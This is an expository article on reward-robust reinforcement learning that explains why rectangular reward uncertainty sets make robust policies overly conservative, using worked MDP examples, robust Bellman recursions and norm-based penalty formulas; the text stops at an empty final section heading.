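# Why rectangular uncertainty sets make reward-robust reinforcement learning too conservative

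## Uncertain rewards and the worst-case objective

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to make a long series of decisions that maximise a numerical reward. The reward function is meant to represent what people want from the agent, but it is often wrong in places. In reward-robust reinforcement learning, the agent therefore plans against a set of possible reward functions and chooses the behaviour that does best under the least favourable of them. How cautious this behaviour is depends on the set's size and shape. The most common shape is rectangular, which allows the reward to be at its worst in every state at once.

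### Markov decision processes and occupancy

The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) of landing in state s′ after action a in state s, a reward R(s, a) for each state-action pair, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, that shrinks the weight of a reward with every step of delay. A policy π is a rule for acting: it gives the probability of each action in each state. Its expected return is the average, over everything that chance might do, of the discounted sum R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

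Consider a warehouse robot with two states, a sorting room and a loading bay. It starts in the sorting room, where it can stay and sort or move to the bay. In the bay it can only stay and load. The reward is 4 for each step of sorting, 4 for each step of loading and 0 for the step spent moving. Let γ be 0.8. Suppose that at every step in the sorting room the robot stays with probability 3/4 and moves with probability 1/4.

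We can find the return by working backwards from state to state. The return from the bay is 4 + 0.8 × 4 + 0.64 × 4 + … = 20. If V is the return from the sorting room, then V = 3/4 × (4 + 0.8V) + 1/4 × (0 + 0.8 × 20), so V = 17.5.

The other way is to count the visits first and put a price on them afterwards. The occupancy measure d of a policy gives, for each state-action pair, the expected discounted number of visits:

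d(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ × Pr(sₜ = s and aₜ = a)

For the robot, the discounted number N of steps in the sorting room satisfies N = 1 + 0.8 × 3/4 × N, which gives N = 2.5. The weights 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … sum to 1/(1−γ) = 5, so the discounted number of steps in the bay is also 2.5. The sorting-room steps split 3 to 1 between sorting and moving, so d is 1.875 for sorting, 0.625 for moving and 2.5 for loading. Multiplying each count by its reward and adding gives 4 × 1.875 + 0 × 0.625 + 4 × 2.5 = 17.5, as before.

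In general, the return is the inner product of reward and occupancy, Σ R(s, a) d(s, a). Grand-Clément (2026) derives this identity in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* by exchanging the order of the expectation and the sum over time. (He calls the occupancy measure the state-action frequencies.) The return is therefore linear in the reward. If the true reward for loading is 3 instead of 4, the robot's return falls by 2.5. If sorting is also worth one unit less, the return falls by a further 1.875. The two errors add because neither changes how often the robot is in each state.

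Occupancy also determines the policy. For example, dividing 1.875 by 2.5 gives back the probability 3/4. A list of counts is possible only if the visits to each state equal the probability of starting there plus the discounted flow into it from all states. These balance conditions are linear equations, and Grand-Clément shows that every non-negative d that meets them belongs to some stationary policy, one that looks only at the current state. Choosing a policy therefore means choosing a point in a region with flat sides, whose corners correspond to deterministic policies. In our example, this region is a line segment. At one end the robot never leaves the sorting room (counts of 5, 0 and 0 for sorting, moving and loading), and at the other it moves at once (0, 1 and 4). The policy above lies five eighths of the way from the first end to the second.

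### Where the uncertainty comes from

An engineer can often estimate transition probabilities by watching the system run, but rewards are harder to estimate this way. Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, call the observability of reward a "convenient fiction", except in settings with simple and objective measures of performance. They say people find it very hard to turn a preference into an exact number, which an MDP requires for every state and action. They add that people confuse the immediate reward of a step with its long-term value. For example, a warehouse manager might give a high reward to the robot's move to the bay, even though the move is good only because it leads to loading later. A reward function written by hand is therefore a proxy that is close to the real goal in some places and inaccurate in others.

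Learning the reward from data replaces these errors with different ones. Gadot, Derman and colleagues (2023) mention two such cases in *Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization*: a reward model (a function that predicts the reward) trained on a limited set of labelled examples, and learning from human feedback or preferences. In both, the agent optimises an estimate, and more than one reward function can fit the labels.

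Sometimes there is no single correct reward function to estimate. Regan and Boutilier observe that a system's dynamics are often fairly stable while the reward varies with the user, so one designer may have to serve people who want different things. *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (McMahan, Gordon and Blum, 2003) gives an early example, an imagined contest for welding robots with three judges. Each judge represents one complete reward function. One prefers speed, another low power consumption, and the third precision, and any of them can disqualify a robot.

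There is little reason in any of these cases to expect the errors in different states to be unrelated. A judge who cares about power, for example, cares about it in every state. In *Eliciting Additive Reward Functions for Markov Decision Processes* (2011), Regan and Boutilier exploit the fact that reward functions often have considerable structure, such as being a sum of separate terms. If a designer gets the weight of one term wrong, the reward is wrong wherever that term appears, and the errors are correlated.

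### The worst case as a game

Call the reward function that the designer has the nominal reward, R0, and the set of reward functions against which the policy should offer protection the uncertainty set, U. The set may be a short list, like the three judges, or a continuous region. *Adversaries in Online Learning Revisited* (2021), for example, gives the case of all reward vectors within a fixed Euclidean distance of the nominal one. The robust return of a policy is its expected return under the worst member of U, and the objective is to make this as large as possible:

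maximise over π the minimum over R in U of Σ R(s, a) d(s, a)

where d is the occupancy measure of π. It is common to read this as a game against a fictional adversary. The planner commits to a policy, and the adversary, who knows the policy, picks one reward function from U. That function then applies in every state for the whole run.

Suppose the warehouse robot will go to one of two clients, and the designer does not know which. Client A values sorting at 0 and loading at 4, while Client B values sorting at 4 and loading at 1. The nominal reward was a first draft that gave both tasks the full value of 4. If the uncertainty set consists of these three reward functions, the returns are as follows.

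| Policy in the sorting room | Nominal reward | Client A | Client B | Robust return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Move at once | 16 | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| Stay with probability 3/4 | 17.5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The policy best for the nominal reward has the worst robust return of the three. The random policy guarantees 10, and no policy can guarantee more. The two clients' rewards average 2 for sorting and 2.5 for loading. Under that average reward, staying forever and moving immediately both earn 10, as does every mixture of them. A policy that earned more than 10 with each client would also earn more than 10 under the average.

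This is a small case of a general result. Grand-Clément proves that the planner secures the same return whether it commits first or responds to an adversary who has committed first, provided the uncertainty set is convex (it contains every average of its members) and compact (closed and bounded). He also shows that when the set is compact, some stationary policy is always optimal, though it may have to randomise, whereas a deterministic policy is always enough in an ordinary MDP.

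All of this assumes that the agent cannot see the rewards it collects. A robot that could see its reward would sort for one step, learn which client it had, and move to the bay if the answer was A, earning at least 12.8 with either client. McMahan and colleagues acknowledge that the no-observation assumption is sometimes unrealistic, but without it their problem becomes planning with a hidden state, which is far harder to solve. Grand-Clément points out that if the uncertainty set is convex and compact, seeing the rewards would not improve the agent's worst-case return. The adversary can then choose the average reward itself, which leaves the robot with nothing useful to learn.

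Planning for the worst case is cautious whatever the shape of the uncertainty set. Regan and Boutilier object to it for this reason and prefer to minimise the largest regret, where regret is the shortfall in return from the best policy for the same reward function. To do this, the robot should stay with probability 5/6, which keeps its return within 8 of the best possible with either client but guarantees a return of only 8. Another less cautious objective is conditional value at risk (CVaR), which averages the return over the worst few per cent of reward functions. Neither alternative addresses the shape of the set, and a planner who keeps the worst-case objective still has to decide which reward functions the adversary may choose.

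Uncertain transitions are harder to handle than uncertain rewards. An error in one transition probability changes which states the agent visits later, which Gadot and colleagues compare to a butterfly effect. A reward error changes only what each visit is worth. With uncertain transitions, the return is no longer linear in the unknown quantities, and Grand-Clément shows that even finding the worst case for one fixed policy can be NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist.

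Much of the work on robust MDPs addresses that harder problem, and makes it manageable by assuming that the adversary chooses independently in each state. This assumption, called rectangularity, lets a planner solve for the worst case one state at a time. Researchers have also applied it to uncertain rewards, where Gadot and colleagues argue that its only justification is computational convenience. In their example, a self-driving car that plans under rectangular reward uncertainty becomes so cautious that it never approaches its destination. Regan and Boutilier raised a similar worry about their own criterion in 2009. They wrote that splitting the regret problem into stages would give the adversary too much power, since it could then set the rewards at each stage independently.

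For the warehouse robot, an adversary that can choose rewards separately in each state combines client A's reward for sorting with client B's reward for loading. Sorting is then worth 0 and loading 1, which matches neither client's view. Under these rewards, staying forever guarantees 0, the random policy 2.5, and moving at once 4. The planner therefore sends the robot straight to the bay for a guarantee of 4, although the random policy would guarantee 10 if the rewards had to come from one of the two clients. This gap arises with only two states and two clients, and real problems have many more states in which the adversary can mix different clients' rewards.

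## How rectangular and coupled reward sets are defined

With a rectangular uncertainty set, an adversary can choose combinations that mix the two clients' rewards, whereas with a coupled set it must take all the rewards from a single client.

For an uncertainty set U of reward functions, U(s, a) is the set of values that its members assign to the pair (s, a), and U(s) is the set of lists of rewards that its members assign to the actions of state s.

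- The set U is (s,a)-rectangular if it is the Cartesian product of the sets U(s, a). This means that we can pick one value from each U(s, a), in any combination, and always end up with a member of U.
- It is s-rectangular if it is the Cartesian product of the sets U(s). We can then combine the lists of different states freely, but each list comes as a package.
- It is coupled if it is not s-rectangular. A choice of reward in one state then rules out some choices in others.

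Every (s,a)-rectangular set is also s-rectangular, but many s-rectangular sets are not (s,a)-rectangular.

Grand-Clément gives an equivalent test: a set is s-rectangular if and only if, for any two of its members, every mixture that follows one or the other in each state is also in the set. For the robot, following client B in the sorting room and client A in the bay gives 4 for sorting and 4 for loading, which is the nominal reward and therefore in the set. Following A in the sorting room and B in the bay gives 0 for sorting and 1 for loading, which is not in the set, and one missing combination is enough to make the set coupled.

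A quicker way to spot coupling is to look for an unknown number that appears in the rewards of two states, such as an uncertain weight in a sum of terms. The rewards are coupled because the adversary must use the same value in both states.

### Boxes, cylinders and balls

The simplest case to draw has two states with one action each. A reward function is then a point in the plane, with the first state's reward on the horizontal axis and the second state's on the vertical axis. If each reward can lie anywhere in its own interval, the uncertainty set is a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes.

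A disc of radius α around the nominal reward fits inside such a box, but it is coupled. If an adversary lowers the first reward by the full α, to the leftmost point of the disc, the second reward must keep its nominal value. A slanted line segment is more restrictive, because fixing one reward also fixes the other. For example, rewards of 1 + t and 1 − t, where t is an unknown number between −1 and 1, trace a segment from (0, 2) to (2, 0).

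When every state has only one action, s-rectangular and (s,a)-rectangular sets are the same, so telling them apart requires a state with at least two actions, such as the robot's sorting room. The robot has three rewards (sorting, moving and loading), so its reward functions are points in three-dimensional space. If all three rewards are uncertain, a radius of α produces a different solid for each kind of set.

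| Kind of set | Condition on the rewards | Shape for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| (s,a)-rectangular | Each reward lies within α of its nominal value | Cube |
| s-rectangular | Each state's list of rewards lies within Euclidean distance α of its nominal list | Cylinder |
| Coupled | The whole reward function lies within Euclidean distance α of the nominal one | Ball |

The cylinder's base is a disc, for the two actions of the sorting room, and its height is an interval, for loading. Gadot and colleagues compare these conditions to budgets for the adversary. In the cube each state-action pair has its own budget, in the cylinder each state has one, and in the ball a single budget covers all state-action pairs.

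Gadot and colleagues work with a family of coupled sets that are balls in the Lp norm, (Σ |x|ᵖ)^(1/p), taken over all state-action pairs together. The Euclidean ball is the case p = 2. They describe the whole family as non-rectangular, but the one exception is the limit as p goes to infinity, where the norm becomes the largest single error and the ball becomes a cube, which is (s,a)-rectangular.

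A coupled set can be reasonable even when the reward errors in different states are statistically independent. Independent errors have a rectangular range, but a designer rarely wants to guard against all of it. Suppose that the errors in two states are independent and normally distributed with the same standard deviation σ. The smallest region that contains the true rewards with 95% probability is a disc of radius about 2.45σ. The box around this disc includes the corner where both rewards fall short by 2.45σ, which the disc excludes. Both rewards fall short by at least that much in only about one case in 20,000.

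### The rectangular hull

The rectangular hull of a coupled set U is the smallest rectangular set that contains it. The s-rectangular hull is the product of the sets U(s), and the (s,a)-rectangular hull is the product of the sets U(s, a). These products are the smallest possible because a rectangular set that contains U must also contain every combination of the pieces found in U. *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, Si and Wang, 2024) calls the same construction the "rectangular extension".

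For the ball, the s-rectangular hull is the cylinder and the (s,a)-rectangular hull is the cube. For the segment from (0, 2) to (2, 0), both hulls are the full square between (0, 0) and (2, 2), so the adversary can now set both rewards to 0, although the two rewards on the segment always add up to 2. For the robot's three reward functions, both hulls add only the missing combination, and they agree because the reward for moving is certain. The (s,a)-rectangular hull always contains the s-rectangular hull, which contains the original set, so moving from the set to the s-rectangular hull, and then to the (s,a)-rectangular hull, never raises a policy's robust return.

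Researchers first defined these shapes for uncertain transition probabilities. Grand-Clément traces the basic idea to a 1973 paper by Satia and Lave, and credits the present form of the (s,a)-rectangular model to Iyengar's *Robust Dynamic Programming* (2005) and Nilim and El Ghaoui's *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (2005). Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) generalised this model to s-rectangular sets in an earlier work also called *Robust Markov Decision Processes*. The definitions for rewards are the same, with lists of rewards in place of lists of transition probabilities.

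### The robust Bellman recursion

Rectangularity became standard because it permits dynamic programming, which replaces one long decision problem with a small problem in each state. The method works with a value function v, which gives the return from each state onward. In an ordinary MDP, the value of a state under a policy is the expected reward of the next step plus γ times the expected value of the state that follows. The robust Bellman recursion adds a minimum over the uncertainty set:

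v_new(s) = min over R in U of Σₐ π(a | s) [R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)]

One sweep applies this formula in every state, and the next sweep starts from the results.

Suppose the robot stays in the sorting room with probability 3/4 and the adversary chooses from the rectangular hull, so that sorting pays 0 or 4 and loading pays 1 or 4 in any combination. Both states start with a value of 0. In the first sweep, the bay's value rises to 1, the lowest reward for loading. The sorting room's value stays at 0, because the lowest reward for sorting is 0 and moving also pays 0. In the second sweep, the bay's value becomes 1 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8, and the sorting room's becomes 3/4 × (0 + 0.8 × 0) + 1/4 × (0 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.2. With further sweeps, the values converge to 5 in the bay and 2.5 in the sorting room.

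To find the best policy rather than evaluate a given one, the planner also picks the action probabilities in each state that maximize this minimum. The value of the sorting room then approaches 4, and the best action there is to move immediately.

These answers are correct for the hull. The minima came from a reward of 0 for sorting and a reward of 1 for loading, and the hull contains a reward function with both. The value of 2.5 is therefore the policy's ordinary return under that reward function, and no other member of the hull gives a lower return, because none gives a lower reward in either state. In general, the recursion gives the true worst case for a policy if a single member of U attains the minimum in every state. If no member attains the minimum in all the states the policy visits, the result is too low.

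When only the rewards are uncertain, the term with v in the recursion is the same for every R, so for a fixed policy the adversary makes the same choice in every sweep. Planning against an (s,a)-rectangular set is equivalent to solving an ordinary MDP in which every state-action pair has its lowest possible reward.

An s-rectangular set is harder to plan against because the adversary's choice within a state depends on how often the policy takes each action. Grand-Clément gives an example with one state and two actions, whose rewards are either 1 and 0 or 0 and 1. This set is s-rectangular because there is only one state. A policy that takes each action half the time earns an average of 1/2 per step in either case, while a policy that always takes the same action may earn nothing. The (s,a)-rectangular hull also contains the rewards 0 and 0, so no policy can guarantee a positive reward against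 it.

### What the recursion offers

The recursion is a contraction. If two estimates of v differ by at most ε in every state, after one sweep they differ by at most γε. Repeated sweeps therefore converge to a single fixed point from any starting guess. With γ = 0.8, 21 sweeps reduce the largest error by more than 99%. This procedure, called value iteration, is one of several algorithms that depend on such a fixed point. Grand-Clément and colleagues consider fixed-point equations central to virtually all current methods for robust MDPs.

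Another advantage is that the planner does not need to know where the agent will start. If the set is s-rectangular, convex and compact, one stationary policy is optimal from every starting state and for every distribution over starting states. Grand-Clément explains this by comparing the planner with the adversary. In any MDP, the planner can choose action probabilities independently in each state, so the set of stationary policies is a Cartesian product. Rectangularity lets the adversary choose independently in each state too. Once the policy is fixed, the adversary faces an ordinary MDP whose "actions" in state s are the members of U(s), and ordinary MDPs always have a solution that is optimal from every starting state.

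An (s,a)-rectangular set also allows the optimal policy to be deterministic. It suits algorithms that learn Q-values, which measure the return after a particular action in a particular state. Gadot and colleagues point out that one reward function is worst for the values of all states at once if the set is s-rectangular, but that the set must be (s,a)-rectangular for one reward function to be worst for all Q-values at once.

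With a coupled reward set, Grand-Clément shows that the best policy can depend on where the agent starts. When the warehouse robot starts in the sorting room, its best policy is to stay with probability 3/4. If it instead starts in the bay half the time, it will do a lot of loading whatever its policy. Client B values loading at only 1, so the robot should sort more when it can. The best probability of staying rises to 27/28, which guarantees 11.25, compared with 7.5 under the old policy.

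### How far these advantages require rectangularity

Grand-Clément and colleagues study uncertain transitions with known rewards, where the reward r(s, a, s′) can depend on the next state s′. They ask which sets of transition probabilities make the recursion give the right worst-case return for every stationary policy, every reward function of this form, every discount factor in [0, 1), and every starting distribution. They prove that a convex and compact set does this if and only if it is s-rectangular. If the recursion takes the minimum separately for each action, the same theorem holds with (s,a)-rectangular sets.

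The proof turns on a condition that they call simultaneous solvability. Set the discount factor to 0, so that only the first step counts, and let the policy take all actions equally often. In each state, the recursion then minimises a linear function of the transition probabilities out of that state, and the known rewards determine the function. The result is correct for every starting distribution only if one member of the set attains all these minima. Since the test covers every reward function, we can choose rewards that make any corner of one state's set the unique minimiser there, and choose a corner for each of the other states in the same way. A set that passes must therefore contain every combination of corners. If it is convex, it must also contain everything between them, which is the whole Cartesian product. (For sets with curved sides, a limiting argument leads to the same conclusion.)

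Without convexity, a few non-rectangular sets pass for a trivial reason. For example, the set containing only the four corners of a square and its centre is not rectangular, because it lacks the midpoints of the sides. But the centre is never the only minimiser of a linear function, so the adversary never needs it.

In his own notes, Grand-Clément extends the result from evaluating policies to planning. The convex hull of a compact set of transition probabilities adds every average of the set's members. The recursion gives the best robust return against this convex hull in every problem if and only if the hull is s-rectangular. He also shows that, with at least two states and two actions, a convex and compact set is s-rectangular if and only if, for every reward function and discount factor, some policy is optimal from every start. If that policy also has to be deterministic, the convex hull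 of the set must be (s,a)-rectangular.

These theorems rely on allowing the full range of reward functions. If the reward can depend only on the current state and action, a weaker condition is enough for the recursion to evaluate policies correctly, and some non-rectangular sets of transitions meet it. Using these sets offers little benefit, however, because every stationary policy has the same worst-case return over such a set as over its rectangular hull, as Grand-Clément and colleagues show.

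The theorems also do not carry over directly to uncertain rewards with known transitions. Suppose there are two states with one action each, and both rewards equal an unknown number t between 0 and 2. This set is the segment from (0, 0) to (2, 2), so it is coupled. Both rewards are lowest at t = 0, and the recursion is correct for all transition probabilities, discount factors and starting distributions. The adversary's objective weights each reward by its nonnegative occupancy, so lowering a reward never helps the planner. In the theorems about transitions, by contrast, a suitable choice of known rewards can give the adversary a reason to move the probabilities in any direction. Rectangularity is therefore sufficient but not necessary for the recursion to handle uncertain rewards. The minima of different states must be attainable together, which they are not on the segment from (0, 2) to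 (2, 0).

### Running the recursion on a coupled set

The recursion can run on any set, including one whose minima are incompatible. Gadot and colleagues prove that it then converges to the value for the s-rectangular hull, both for evaluating a fixed policy and for planning.

To prove this, let C be the s-rectangular hull of U, and fix a state s and an estimate v. The minimum in the recursion depends on R only through the list of rewards in state s. This list ranges over U(s) as R ranges over U, and also as R ranges over C, since C is the product of the sets U(s). The two minima are therefore equal for every state and every v, so the recursions on U and C are the same operation and have the same fixed point. Because C is s-rectangular, that fixed point is the true worst-case value for C. The argument also covers planning, since the planner maximises the same quantity in both cases.

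Gadot and colleagues credit Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem with the corresponding result for transitions. Grand-Clément and colleagues add that the recursion converges to the value for the larger, (s,a)-rectangular hull if it takes the minimum for each action separately before averaging over the policy's actions. The position of the minimum therefore determines which hull the programmer is using.

In the robot example, running the recursion on the three original reward functions produces the same values as the earlier sweeps, so it assigns the random policy a robust return of 2.5 instead of the true 10.

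Nothing in the output reveals the problem. The recursion is a contraction whatever the shape of the set, so the values settle down just as quickly as they would for a rectangular one. The error is at least always on the cautious side, because the hull contains every reward function in the original set. A programmer can also check for it afterwards by collecting the minimising rewards from all the states and asking whether they form a member of U. If they do, the value is exact for that policy. For the robot they do not. (If a state has several minimising lists, the programmer has to try each combination before concluding that the value is too low.)

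Gadot and colleagues conclude that the recursion can be overly conservative on coupled sets, especially in large state spaces, where the hull can be much larger than the set. They instead use methods based on the occupancy measure. A larger hull does not always mean a lower value, as the segment from (0, 0) to (2, 2) shows, so the size of the error has to be calculated for each set.

Other researchers have tried to relax rectangularity while keeping dynamic programming, mainly for uncertain transitions. In an r-rectangular set, which Goh and colleagues introduced in 2018, the transition probabilities of every state-action pair are a fixed weighted average of r underlying distributions. The adversary chooses each distribution independently, and an error in one affects every pair that uses it. But Grand-Clément and colleagues show that when rewards do not depend on the next state, compact r-rectangular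 sets give the same worst-case returns as their (s,a)-rectangular hulls. The same would happen if rewards were weighted averages of r unknown numbers, because the adversary would set every number to its lowest value, which is worst in all states at once. *Robust MDPs with K-Rectangular Uncertainty* (Mannor, Mebel and Xu, 2016) instead uses k-rectangular sets, where once the parameters of some states are known, the set of possibilities for the rest can take at most k different forms. The planner adds the current form to the state and can then use dynamic programming on the enlarged problem.

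## What each kind of set subtracts from a policy's return

A policy's penalty is its nominal return minus its robust return. For the warehouse robot's random policy, which stays in the sorting room with probability 3/4, the penalty is 17.5 − 10 = 7.5 with the three original reward functions and 17.5 − 2.5 = 15 with their rectangular hull. Computing these penalties required comparing individual reward functions, but if the uncertainty set is a norm ball around the nominal reward, a short formula gives the penalty from the occupancy measure.

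### Three penalties from one inequality

Write each member of the set as R0 + x, where x lists the errors, one for each state-action pair. Since the return is linear in the reward, the errors change it by Σ x(s, a) d(s, a). The penalty is the largest loss that the set allows:

penalty = maximum over the allowed x of −Σ x(s, a) d(s, a)

The penalty depends on the shape of the uncertainty set and on the states and actions the policy visits, but not on the nominal reward.

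Hölder's inequality limits the size of such sums. It applies to any two lists of numbers x and y, and to any p and q between 1 and infinity for which 1/p + 1/q = 1:

|Σ xᵢyᵢ| ≤ ‖x‖_p ‖y‖_q

Here ‖x‖_p is the Lp norm. If p is 2, q is also 2. If p is 1, q is infinity, and ‖y‖_q is the largest absolute value in the list. For any y and any bound on ‖x‖_p, some x reaches the limit, so the inequality gives the exact maximum. The three kinds of set differ in how much of the list the inequality applies to at once.

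- In an (s,a)-rectangular set, the reward of each pair can be wrong by up to its own radius α(s, a). The adversary lowers every reward by the full amount, so the penalty is Σ d(s, a) α(s, a).
- In an s-rectangular set, the errors in state s have an Lp norm of at most α(s). Let d(s) be the discounted number of visits to the state and π_s the list of its action probabilities, so that d(s, a) = d(s) π(a | s). By Hölder's inequality, the largest loss in the state is d(s) α(s) ‖π_s‖_q. The adversary can cause this loss in every state at once, so the penalty is Σ d(s) α(s) ‖π_s‖_q.
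- In a coupled ball, the whole list of errors has an Lp norm of at most α. Applying the inequality once to the whole list gives a penalty of α‖d‖_q.

In *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Kumar, Derman and colleagues (2023) subtract the two rectangular penalties one state at a time in the robust Bellman recursion. Gadot and colleagues derive the coupled penalty, which generally does not split by state because ‖d‖_q is not a sum of separate terms for each state.

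For the robot's random policy, the counts are 1.875 for sorting, 0.625 for moving and 2.5 for loading. Let every radius be 1 and the norm Euclidean (p = 2). The (s,a)-rectangular penalty is the sum of the counts, which is 5. The s-rectangular penalty is 2.5 × √(0.75² + 0.25²) + 2.5 × 1 ≈ 4.48, and the coupled penalty is √(1.875² + 0.625² + 2.5²) ≈ 3.19.

### The adversary's choice of reward

Gadot and colleagues also work out which reward function in the coupled ball is worst for a given policy:

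R(s, a) = R0(s, a) − α (d(s, a) / ‖d‖_q)^(q−1)

This follows from the condition for equality in Hölder's inequality, which is that |xᵢ|^p must be proportional to |yᵢ|^q. The condition determines the relative sizes of the errors, and their overall scale depends on the radius. Multiplying each error by its count and summing gives α Σ d(s, a)^q / ‖d‖_q^(q−1), which simplifies to the penalty α‖d‖_q.

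The choice of p determines how the adversary divides its budget.

When p is infinity, the ball is a cube. In the formula, q is 1 and the exponent is 0, so every reward falls by α and the penalty is α/(1−γ).

When p is 2, each reward falls in proportion to the number of visits. With a radius of 1, the reward for loading falls by 0.78, for sorting by 0.59 and for moving by 0.20. The squares of these reductions sum to 1, the most the radius allows.

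When p is 1, the absolute errors sum to at most α. The adversary puts all of α on the pair that the policy visits most, so the penalty is α times the largest count. For the robot, the reward for loading falls by 1 and the penalty is 2.5. If several pairs tie for the most visits, the adversary can divide α among them in any way, and Gadot and colleagues divide it equally.

With the coupled ball, the worst reward therefore depends on the policy. If the robot loads less and sorts more, the adversary moves part of its budget from loading to sorting. Kumar and colleagues show that with an (s,a)-rectangular set, the worst reward is R0(s, a) − α(s, a) for every policy. With an s-rectangular set, the worst reward is R0(s, a) − α(s) (π(a | s) / ‖π_s‖_q)^(q−1), which depends on the policy's action probabilities in the state but not on how often the policy visits that state.

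### An example with four states

Suppose an MDP has four states with four actions each, and γ is 0.9, so the discounted visits sum to 10. Assume that every policy visits the four states equally often, or 2.5 times each. The norm is Euclidean and every radius is 1. One policy takes a fixed action in each state, and another chooses evenly among all four actions.

| Kind of set | Penalty with one fixed action per state | Penalty with four equally likely actions |
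|---|---|---|
| (s,a)-rectangular | 10 | 10 |
| s-rectangular | 10 | 5 |
| Coupled | 5 | 2.5 |

With fixed actions, the policy uses four of the sixteen state-action pairs, 2.5 times each. Both rectangular penalties are 4 × 2.5 × 1 = 10, while the coupled penalty is √(4 × 2.5²) = 5. With random actions, each of the sixteen pairs has a count of 0.625. The (s,a)-rectangular penalty is the sum of the counts, so it stays at 10. The s-rectangular penalty halves to 5 because ‖π_s‖ falls from 1 to √(4 × 0.25²) = 0.5. The coupled penalty is √(16 × 0.625²) = 2.5.

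The differences come from errors that the rectangular sets allow and the ball excludes. Against the policy with fixed actions, a rectangular adversary lowers four rewards by 1 each. This error has Euclidean length 2, twice the radius of the ball, so the coupled adversary can lower the four rewards by only 1/2 each. Against the random policy, the (s,a)-rectangular adversary lowers all sixteen rewards by 1 each, an error of length 4, while the coupled adversary can lower them by only 1/4 each. The gap widens as the number of states grows.

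### How a policy can lower its penalty

With equal radii, the (s,a)-rectangular penalty is α/(1−γ) for every policy, because the visits always sum to 1/(1−γ). Subtracting the same number from every return does not change how the policies rank, so the robust policy is the nominal one. In the example, the guarantee is 10 lower than the nominal return, but the planner chooses the same policy as it would without the uncertainty set. A larger radius lowers the guarantee further without changing the policy.

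A policy can lower the s-rectangular penalty by randomising. With A actions, ‖π_s‖_q is 1 for a deterministic choice and A^(−1/p) for a uniform one. The adversary must divide the state's budget among the actions the policy uses. Kumar and colleagues say this is why an s-rectangular set may have no deterministic optimal policy. Dividing time evenly between states does not lower the penalty in the same way, because each state has its own budget. With equal radii, a policy that takes one fixed action in each state has a penalty of α/(1−γ) whether it visits one state or a hundred.

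The coupled penalty falls when a policy spreads its visits over more state-action pairs, whether by randomising or by visiting more states. It is largest, at α/(1−γ), when a single pair gets all the visits. With n pairs, its minimum is n^(−1/p) × α/(1−γ), reached when all pairs are visited equally often. The transition probabilities often make this impossible. Spreading visits also lowers nominal return, so the best policy balances that loss against the smaller penalty.

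Under the nominal reward, the warehouse robot's best policy is to stay in the sorting room forever, which earns 20. With a Euclidean ball, sometimes moving to the bay guarantees a higher return than always staying once the radius exceeds 0.8. At a radius of 1, always staying guarantees 15, while staying with probability 0.95 guarantees 15.12. At a radius of 2, the best probability of staying is 0.87, which guarantees 11.57, compared with 10 for always staying. As the radius grows, the best probability approaches 17/22, or about 0.77, where the counts are as even as possible.

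With an s-rectangular set and the same radius in both rooms, the robot should stay forever unless the radius exceeds 4. A policy of moving randomises the robot's actions in the sorting room, but the robot then spends the rest of its time in the bay, where it has only one action and the adversary has a separate budget.

Shrinking the rectangular set does not reproduce the coupled behaviour. In the four-state example, halving every radius lowers the rectangular penalty for fixed actions from 10 to 5, which matches the ball. But a policy that always takes the same action in a single state would also have a penalty of 5 under the smaller rectangular set, whereas its penalty under the ball is 10. The smaller set therefore gives no reason to prefer one of these policies to the other.

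Spreading visits gives little protection against a coupled set when the rewards tend to be too high for the same reason. A Euclidean ball allows errors equally in every direction, but an ellipsoid, xᵀΣ⁻¹x ≤ α², can account for correlation through the matrix Σ, which describes how errors vary together. The penalty is then α√(dᵀΣd). Suppose a policy has 10 visits to divide between two pairs whose errors have variance 1 and correlation ρ, with α = 1. Putting all visits on one pair gives a penalty of 10. An even split lowers this to 7.07 if ρ is 0, but only to 9.75 if ρ is 0.9.

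### When the radii differ

An (s,a)-rectangular set with unequal radii affects behaviour because it makes pairs with a larger radius less attractive. Suppose the robot's reward for sorting may be wrong by 3, its reward for loading by 1 and its reward for moving not at all. In the worst case, sorting then earns 1 and loading earns 3. Always staying to sort guarantees a return of 5, while moving at once to load guarantees 12. The robust policy therefore abandons sorting, the only task the nominal policy performs, as it did with the rectangular hull of the two clients' rewards.

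Giving up a task entirely is typical behavior under a penalty that is linear in the number of visits. In the earlier example of four states with one fixed action each, suppose that errors in the last state can be twice as large as in the others. Suppose also that the policy can spend any number of its 10 visits on the last state and divides the rest equally among the first three.

| Visits to the uncertain state | Rectangular penalty | Coupled penalty |
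|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 12.5 | 6.61 |
| 0.77 | 10.77 | 5.55 |
| 0 | 10 | 5.77 |

The rectangular penalty is lowest when the policy never enters the uncertain state, while the coupled penalty is lowest when the policy visits it about 0.77 times, a quarter as often as each other state. Under the coupled penalty, avoiding the state would concentrate visits too much on the others.

The coupled figures come from a weighted norm. Gadot and colleagues extend their formula to sets of the form (Σ w(s, a) |x(s, a)|^p)^(1/p) ≤ α, where a larger weight w(s, a) means that the designer has more trust in the reward for that state-action pair. The penalty is still α times a norm of the counts, but each count is first divided by w(s, a)^(1/p). The last state in the table has a weight of 1/4, so with p = 2 its count doubles. Every weight must be positive, because a weight of 0 would let the adversary lower that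 reward without limit.

Linear penalties can also stop an agent from acting. Suppose a vehicle can drive around the four states for a nominal reward of 1 per step or stay parked for a certain reward of 0. Driving has a nominal return of 10. If every driving reward has an uncertainty radius of 1.5, the rectangular penalty is 15, so driving has a robust return of −5 and the planner leaves the vehicle parked. With a coupled ball of radius 1.5, the penalty is 7.5, so driving still guarantees a return of 2.5. The overcautious self-driving car that Gadot and colleagues describe could get stuck this way.

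### Policy regularisation as reward robustness

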